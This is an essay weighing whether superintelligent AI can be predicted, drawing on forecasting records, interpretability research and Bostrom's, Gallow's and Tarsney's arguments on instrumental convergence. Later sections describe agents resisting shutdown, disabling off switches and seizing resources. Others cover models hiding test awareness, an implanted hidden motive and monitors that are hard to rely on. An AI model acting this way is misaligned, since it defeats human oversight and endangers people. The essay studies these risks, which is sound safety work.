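This argument extends the point about Deep Blue's moves to every subject. It seems roughly right within its narrow scope. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions. A person doesn't need to be a grandmaster to predict correctly that a chess engine will capture an undefended queen. The proof also assumes that the person has no help. Even a beginner with a second copy of Deep Blue could find out each move in advance by running the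 copy, provided that the program makes no random choices.

The proof also doesn't support the step from "no definition" to "no prediction". It needs a definition of intelligence good enough to rank minds, and it would work equally well if everyone agreed on a perfect one. Similarly, Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that the surprise will be proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the machine, which makes sense only if that difference is measurable.

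He also appeals to computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and can't compute. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, concerns questions about how programs behave. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer it correctly for every program.

No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". If one existed, a programmer could write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Contrary would stop without printing anything if the checker's output was "yes", and would print "attack" if the output was "no", so the checker would be wrong about Contrary. The same argument rules out a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will send emails or delete files.

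The theorem rules out a method that works for all possible programs, which nobody needs, so it doesn't prove that nobody can predict what an AI will do. Anyone who reads a one-line program that prints "hello" can see that it will never print "attack". A checker can also avoid mistakes if it is allowed to output "don't know" for programs like Contrary. And if the question has a time limit, such as whether a program will print "attack" in its first million steps, the checker can answer it by running the program for that many steps.

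Rice's theorem applies to all software, including payroll software, which people can predict well enough to plan their spending. So the theorem can't explain why AI in particular should be hard to predict. A defender of Yampolskiy could fairly reply that programmers can read a payroll system's code, that nobody can read a large neural network in the same way, and that the theorem rules out a universal tool to do it for us, so people will need separate evidence about each system or type of system. Gathering that evidence is a real burden, but it comes from how neural networks work, not from how anyone defines intelligence.

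Yampolskiy similarly appeals to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. But he also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules) and found that even irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarser level of description. One can predict the large-scale pattern without tracking individual cells, much as one can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking its molecules.

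Yampolskiy concedes most of what an opponent of step 2 would want. He accepts that people can predict a superintelligence's behaviour statistically, better than chance, and that they can often predict the overall result without predicting the intermediate steps. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, which almost anyone could accept, since the same is true of bridges.

### How forecasts of AI abilities have turned out

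People have been forecasting AI's capabilities for years without an agreed definition of intelligence, and the target dates of some of those forecasts have passed.

The simplest kind of forecast extends a trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that the index drew on nearly 40 tests at its launch. The index isn't based on a theory of intelligence. Even so, the record score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

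At the start of September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record up to that June. Extended to 12 November, the line gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The trend underestimated this score, which was just inside the top of the interval. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in.

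The trend predicted scores far less accurately when the method of building models changed. Before reasoning models, the record had been rising by about 6 points a year. Extending that earlier trend to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low. That error is nearly as large as the 29-point gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model at the end of 2025.

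A correct forecast of the index would also leave much unknown about what a model can do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where an older rival, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

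Forecasts based on human judgement have a more mixed record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what he and others had expected. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In an earlier review, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI judged the forecasters more favourably. The table combines results from both.

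| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2025 (survey median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, in 2025 (survey median) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
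| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

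The survey's respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. Todd expected a lower score a year later, even though he was more bullish than most of his fellow panelists. Neither group had a definition of intelligence that the other lacked.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

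Todd describes two mistakes in his forecasts. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate of progress and the new one. He also assumed that a test score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%. Scores that double at a low level tend to keep doubling for a while, so he should have expected something closer to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

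A definition of intelligence would not have helped with either. Everyone agreed on what counted as a correct answer to a FrontierMath problem, but most of Todd's panel still predicted far too few correct answers.

A thousand AI researchers were wrong by 28 years about something that was less than two years away. Someone who believes step 2 could take this as evidence that people cannot predict machine intelligence, whatever the reason. It is some evidence for that, and it should make everyone less confident about dates. But the researchers did expect AI to solve such problems eventually, and they were wrong about the timing. Most of the errors were also overestimates of how long AI would take, so a forecaster can partly correct for them by expecting new abilities, including dangerous ones, to arrive earlier than the typical estimate.

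### Where a machine's goals come from

These forecasts were all about what AI would be able to do or how people would use it, not what it would try to do. Deep Blue's programmers could tell what it would try to do by looking at what they had written. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom once suggested that something similar might work for a superintelligence. People might predict what the world will look like after it arrives by working out which values its creators will have. He reasoned that the creators could influence its values and that it would be powerful enough to make the world conform to them.

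Influence may not be enough, though. The developers of a language model choose the examples it learns from and the behaviour they want to reward, and training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. They do not write its goals the way Deep Blue's programmers wrote a criterion for choosing moves. If a model gives helpful answers throughout its training, developers could not tell from its scores alone whether it aims to help people, to win their approval, or to do something else that happened to earn high scores in the situations it was trained on.

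Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence's ends would not be what anyone intended. This is a claim about what goals training will produce. People who expect better results from training dispute it, and the two sides could still disagree if they both adopted Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence. A defender of the argument from unknown intelligence would therefore do better to drop step 1 and start from the fact that nobody fully understands how training produces goals. This ignorance is more modest, because people can reduce it by studying the systems they have already trained.

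## What kinds of mind machines could have, and what kind has been built

People who claim that machine intelligence could take almost any form usually picture every possible mind as a point in a vast space. In this picture, human minds fill one small corner, and nobody knows where a machine's mind will be. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman set out the idea in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". As the science writer Philip Ball explains in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman thought that minds differ in many respects at once, not just in how clever they are. Infants differ from adults in this way, as do chimpanzees from dogs, and all of them from machines.

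Each of these respects is a dimension of the space, but there is no agreed list of them. Intelligence might be one dimension or several, as Hendrycks's ten separate scores suggest. Memory, speed and final goals are also plausible dimensions.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018), a professor of cognitive robotics, points out that a machine could have some features of the human mind without others that always accompany them in people. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. In a 2016 essay, he drew a chart with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. A brick is at the bottom of both scales and a person is near the top. The chart also allows for machines that behave like people but experience nothing, and for what he calls "conscious exotica", which have experiences but are so unlike us that we might not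 recognize them as minds. Human-likeness is the more important axis for the argument from unknown intelligence, because a machine can do harm without experiencing anything.

### Why humans would fill a small region

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* maps possible minds and shows all of humanity as a tiny dot. The dot is inside a larger region of enhanced humans, which is inside a still larger region of whatever they might grow into, and the rest of the map is for stranger minds. The dot is small because people have much the same brain. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so an organ that needs hundreds of genes to work together would fail in most children unless nearly everyone carried those genes. An Alignment Forum article notes that we can safely assume that a complete stranger feels anger and happiness, can see, and speaks a language.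 Humans have these features because of evolution, and a machine need not share them.

Yudkowsky calls "What will AIs be like?" a trick question because it implies that AIs form a natural class, as humans do. Two AI designs, he argues, might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He limits his count to minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of these, a number with about 300 billion digits, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

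This overstates a little, since the chances are not independent. No mind contains the universal checker that Rice's theorem rules out, however many minds there are. But the warning seems right for claims about motives, such as "any intelligent being would value life". People usually reach such claims by imagining what they would do in the machine's place.

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and proves that there are infinitely many of them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an infinite set of minds can still contain little variety. If we take one program that counts as a mind and give it a number to remember, each number produces a different program, but all of these programs might behave in almost exactly the same way.

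### What selects from the space

The main objection to using this picture in step 2 is that the number of possible minds is little help in predicting which ones people will build, because AI developers do not pick minds at random. There are also unimaginably many possible 300-page books, nearly all of them gibberish. Someone who walks into a bookshop can still predict that the books will be in a human language and that many will be about love or crime, because authors and publishers do not pick strings of letters at random.

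Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", meaning sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. The niche for commercial AI is quite narrow. The system has to run on existing chips, learn from data that someone can collect, and do something that customers will pay for. Each requirement rules out most possible designs, even before we consider the machine's attitude to people.

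Yudkowsky would probably accept much of this. He advises against generalizing about all minds, but he still encourages predictions based on a particular mind's makeup.

Selection does not always favour human-like minds, though. *Behaviourism's Revenge*, a paper on relationships between people and AI, notes that for most of the field's history the most impressive machines succeeded by being unlike humans. Deep Blue won at chess by searching far more positions than any person could. Any method that finds good moves can win at chess, but a chatbot has to understand what people mean.

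A more serious problem for the objection is that customers and developers can select only for what they notice, and many different designs could give the same polite answers. To find out which design we got, we have to know how the systems acquired their abilities and what happens inside them.

### How a language model is trained

A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are initially random. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its penalty, or loss, is:

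loss = −ln(the probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

For the text "The capital of France is Paris", the loss on the last word is about 2.3 if the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gives 0.9. Training changes each of the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A language model learns some geography without developers programming it in, because geography helps it predict text and so reduces its loss. Learning about people also reduces the loss. For example, a model can better predict the last chapter of a detective story if it tracks who committed the murder, who knows about it and who is lying. People wrote nearly all of the text using human concepts, so a network that represents those concepts will tend to predict it better. This is the basic reason to expect language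 models to be less alien than a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

At this stage, the model can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant responds helpfully. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, people or automatic tests score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

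According to one theory, which researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model, this later training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model has learned to imitate. Anthropic treats the choice of character as a design problem. Its *Alignment* page says the team works on "the ideal persona" for its assistant, Claude.

If this theory is right, people can predict a fair amount about an assistant from what they know about helpful characters in human writing. But that writing also contains many swindlers and murderous robots, so a character can be thoroughly human-like without being kind. It is also an open question whether a model has anything like an actor behind the character. If it does, people may not be able to predict what the model would do from the character alone, just as an audience can't tell from watching an actor play a doctor what the actor would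 do offstage.

### Concepts and plans that resemble ours

Some studies compare models' concepts directly with people's. Changde Du and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, used a test in which someone sees three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a strawberry, and picks the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models, covering 1,854 objects, and mapped the objects along 66 dimensions that could explain the choices, many of them easy to interpret. The objects formed much the same clusters as in maps of human judgements. The map also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

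This is good evidence that models sort everyday objects roughly as we do, but everyday objects are an easy case because people write about them constantly. Sharing our concepts also doesn't mean sharing our values, since a doctor and a poisoner both need the concept of poison.

Other experiments examine the model's internal computation. Between reading text and producing more of it, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to translate activations into English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. A description earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

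The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. To check whether this was a plan, they edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

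Human poets also choose a rhyme first and write towards it. The model may do this because it learned from human verse, or because planning ahead is the sensible way to write couplets, in which case an alien poet would do it too.

The same tool helped explain a stranger behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. According to the tool's descriptions, the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian, on very little evidence. One conversation mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions led them to faulty training examples in which the question was in English but the answer was still in a foreign language.

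This reply came from an ordinary mistake in the data and a guess about the speaker that people also make, although no sane person would reply this way and it could easily be taken as a sign of an alien mind. Nobody predicted the reply, and the explanation came only afterwards.

### Mechanisms that do not

A model can do something in an inhuman way and then explain it as a human would. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in 2025 by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer. In parallel, another group computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

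This is roughly what we should expect from how models learn. Textbooks often explain carrying the one, so training on text teaches models to give that explanation. But the network can get the answer by any method that reduces the loss. Models should therefore resemble people most in their writing and least in processes that people never write down.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking, so an inaccurate explanation doesn't in itself make a model alien. Models' accounts of themselves are also sometimes accurate. In later work, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

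Models' written reasoning also leaves things out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the activation-to-text method, reports signs that Claude had recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. In another test, which gave the model chances to take destructive actions such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned any suspicion. In real conversations it was under 1%. People keep suspicions to themselves too, but when a model does so, nobody can treat its written reasoning as a full record.

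Uneven abilities, like those in GPT-5's profile, are better evidence of strangeness. Language models seem to have fairly human concepts and characters but much less human machinery. A defender of step 2 can reply that the machinery is what matters, because it will determine what the system does in situations unlike any in its training. That may be right, but it makes the form of these minds only partly unknown, and researchers can work on the unknown part.

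### What interpretability can show

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of the company's research on the subject, opens by saying that "nobody really knows" how modern language models work internally. Developers can read every number in their own models but have trouble saying what the numbers mean.

Activation-to-text tools give partial answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score them by the fraction of variance explained:

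FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers' tools reach between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation. A good score also doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training rewards only the reconstruction, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalize the first copy for drifting too far.

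The descriptions still contain inventions, such as a quoted phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, adds that the descriptions depend on which layer of the network one examines. It also warns against rewarding models for innocent-looking descriptions, since this could teach them to satisfy the reader and make the tool useless for audits.

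Researchers tested how useful the method is with an auditing game. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor then had to find the motive without seeing the data used to implant it. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the activation-to-text tool, and in under 3% with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the test used a fairly small model with a deliberately implanted motive.

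Other methods are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to identify the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons have a single identifiable role. The post adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether this holds for those labs' unpublished designs.

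None of this amounts to a complete account of a model, and the largest teams have stopped making that their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, its leader, Nanda (2025), cited a case where adding a direction to a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey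 does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

This is a setback for anyone who hoped to read a model's goals from its numbers, as programmers could read Deep Blue's goals from its code. But the partial tools also matter for step 2, because a monitor that catches some bad plans is useful even if nobody can explain the whole network.

Rare behaviour is harder to detect by testing. If a model did something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, a test with a million conversations would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an attempt by the Alignment Research Center to estimate such probabilities from the structure of the learned algorithm, without needing to observe the behaviour. If it worked, this method would answer step 2 more directly than anything else here, but several parts of it have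 yet to be developed.

### How far today's models are a guide to later ones

The case that AI resembles human minds depends on its training on human text, which later systems may rely on less. Shanahan describes watching a DeepMind program learn the game Space Invaders purely from its score. It played uselessly for hours and then became extremely good. A person sees aliens and missiles and has some idea what to do from the first minute. The program had no such understanding, and its training did not require any.

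Both human writing and reinforcement learning shape current models, because reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on human writing. As developers do more reinforcement learning, models' behavior will depend more on what earns a high score and less on what a person would have written. There are already signs that the way models reason is changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) relays a report that OpenAI was exploring a technique that would make models reveal even less of their reasoning.

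People do most of their thinking silently, so silent reasoning in a model isn't necessarily alien. But written reasoning has been the easiest evidence to get about what a model is doing, and without it researchers would depend more on tools whose output sometimes includes false details.

AI systems are also starting to help design their successors. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that this is happening across the industry. An AI that designs other AIs would still be limited by chips, data and customers' patience, so it would not choose from the whole space of minds either. But people would understand its choices less well than their own. Sloman also expected the space of designs to have sharp boundaries. If he was right, a modest change to a design could produce a very different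 sort of mind.

In the same essay, Amodei compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His complaint was that those models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. Today's findings might look just as irrelevant in another three years, but models can now do both, so experiments on them are at least about the right kind of behaviour.

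The evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to systems that developers train in much the same way, but it gets weaker with each change of method. Reasoning models broke the earlier trend in Epoch AI's index, and predictions about a machine's character are unlikely to survive such a change better than predictions about its test scores.

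## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Some predictions might hold even if developers change how they build AI, because they depend only on what nearly every goal requires. Someone who knows that a stranger is planning a long journey, but not where, can guess that the stranger will want money and good health. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that people who knew almost nothing about a superintelligence's final goals could similarly predict its behavior by working out what would help with most goals.

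This argument is the strongest attempt to predict how a machine will behave without knowing its goals. If nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to take what people need, then even machines that aren't hostile to people endanger them.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence. A good planner can look for the best plan for any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

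One objection is that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire, which would answer the objection. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, because a machine could have another desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs recommend. (Whether a machine with general intelligence would revise its goals on reflection is a separate question, since his definition leaves that ability out.)

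The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. It implies that a very intelligent machine won't necessarily have goals we would like, but it gives no probability that the machine's goals will be bad.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals would help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom names five such goals and gives exceptions to each.

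| Instrumental goal | Why it would usually help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its final goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Others will only make a deal with an agent that changes its goals |
| Better reasoning and more information | The agent makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice, or learning costs too much |
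| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it is worth |
| Resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to get |

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of a creature that outgrows its need for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

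The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a bolder version of the argument in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), which described tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources to win more games.

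Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers gave it. This seems right about Deep Blue. No sequence of chess moves stops a person from unplugging the computer, so more computing power would only have made Deep Blue better at chess. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that plans in the wider world, such as one that runs a company's servers. But it does show that Omohundro's prediction holds only if an intelligent agent also has a goal about what happens in the world and some understanding of how its own shutdown would affect that goal.

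### Harm without hatred

Suppose a powerful machine has the single final goal of calculating digits of pi. The goal has nothing to do with people, but more computers would produce more digits, and computers need electricity, metal and land that people are using. People might also switch the machine off. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources".

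A conflict could then grow without hatred. People notice that the machine is taking over the power grid and plan to shut the machine down. The machine expects this and disables its off switch, because it would produce fewer digits if it were shut down. People who foresee that have a reason to act sooner, which gives the machine a reason to act sooner still. By this point the machine is hostile in the sense that it is trying to defeat people, but this hostility is only instrumental and would end if people stopped being an obstacle.

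A modest goal might not prevent an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has no better use for the resources.

An AI's good behaviour might not last. A machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi may get the most digits by helping people while it depends on them. Bostrom warns that if it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn", even though its final goal would be the same.

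Hostility as a final goal is a separate and much narrower possibility, because a machine that wanted people to suffer for its own sake would need a goal that refers to people and to what hurts them. Goals such as calculating digits of pi or counting grains of sand refer to neither. Benevolence is narrow for the same reason. On Bostrom's reasoning, harmful indifference is therefore the expected case for a powerful machine whose designers failed to give it a goal they chose.

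Instrumental hostility can become final in at least one way. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its own goals and show others that it had done so. Its threats would then be believable, because it would retaliate even when doing so harmed it. If deterrence failed, people in a conflict that started over electricity would face a machine that wanted to hurt them as an end in itself.

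### A choice among four outcomes

For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, nobody knows which the agent prefers, and we treat every ranking from best to worst as equally likely, with no ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings, and each outcome comes top in six of them.

An agent with unknown goals has two options. Option 1 leads to outcome A, and option 2 lets the agent choose later between B, C and D. The agent takes option 2 unless A is its favourite, so it takes option 2 in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability that it takes option 2 is 3/4. If option 2 offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%. If A is "people shut the agent down" and the other outcomes are things it could do if it stayed on, the agent will probably resist shutdown.

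Suppose instead that the agent has four options, each leading to one certain outcome. It chooses each with probability 1/4, so there is no convergence on any one option. We are equally ignorant of its goals in both cases, so the prediction in the first case comes entirely from the unequal number of outcomes that the two options leave open.

The 3/4 figure also depends on the agent being able to pick its favourite later. If option 2 led instead to a random draw from B, C and D, the agent would have no general reason to prefer it. It would be comparing A with the average of the other three, and if we know nothing about how much it values each outcome, A is as likely to be above that average as below it.

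### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claims on a more general version of this example. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A function D gives each way the world could turn out, W, a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(W, if she does the act) × D(W), added up over every W

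Gallow grants Bostrom that, without careful design, we should treat Sia's desires as a random sample from all possible desires. He interprets this as three assumptions. First, we expect every W to satisfy her equally well. Second, our uncertainty is symmetric, so a W is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, learning how much she likes one W gives us no information about how much she likes any other.

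In a one-off decision, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If her choice is between seizing a power station and dancing the Macarena, the odds are even. Gallow also proves that if she has three acts available, and might care about which act she performs as well as its consequences, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

But he finds three biases, and so some truth in the convergence thesis.

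One is towards acts that leave less to chance. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that our uncertainty about each W follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then:

σ × √(the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results)

If an act's result is certain, the standard deviation of its value is σ. If the act has three equally likely results, the standard deviation is σ × √(3 × 1/9), or about 0.58σ, because good and bad results partly cancel out. An act whose value is more spread out is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be quite small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent, Sia, chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

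Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. The three possible results are that she gets a with her old desires, b with her old desires, or a with her new ones. She changes her desires only if she likes the third result best. If each result is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

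The third bias is towards choices that leave more choices for later. If Sia sees a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one, she will usually pass up the first prize, because there is a 4/5 chance she prefers one of the others. This is the four-outcome example with one more outcome.

Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology, self-improvement or survival. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. New technology and greater intelligence might also make the results of Sia's actions harder to foresee, so the bias against chance could make Sia less likely to pursue them.

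An agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to stay alive. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing has a one in six chance of killing her, but it opens up many more sequences of choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

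Gallow is right that resource-seeking does not follow from the idea of rationality alone, but he may understate the importance of his third bias. People usually want money because it gives them more choices later, and a machine could value electricity and computers for the same reason. When resources are easy to acquire and open up further choices, the bias should favour acquiring them. To make this precise, we need a way to tell when one position offers more choices than another.

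### Tarsney's results about power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent that can guarantee outcome B, guarantee outcome C or toss a coin between them has more power than one that can only toss the coin.

Tarsney describes ignorance about an agent's goals with three conditions, which ask for less than Gallow's:

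- **Symmetry:** if we swap the values that the agent gives to any outcomes, the new assignment is exactly as likely as the old one.
- **Regularity:** we don't rule out any range of possible values in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** the probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, since it would then have no goals to speak of.

He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will keep doing so with the same goals. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. If this agent can freely choose between two positions, one larger than the other, its choice depends on the sense in which that position is larger.

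| How the larger position compares with the smaller | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Chooses the larger with probability above 1/2 |
| It offers all the same lotteries, and every small change to any of them | Chooses the larger with probability 1 |
| It would offer all the same lotteries and more if we relabelled the outcomes | Chooses the larger with probability at least 1/2 |
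| It would offer all the same lotteries and every small change to them if we relabelled the outcomes | Chooses the larger with probability above 1/2 |

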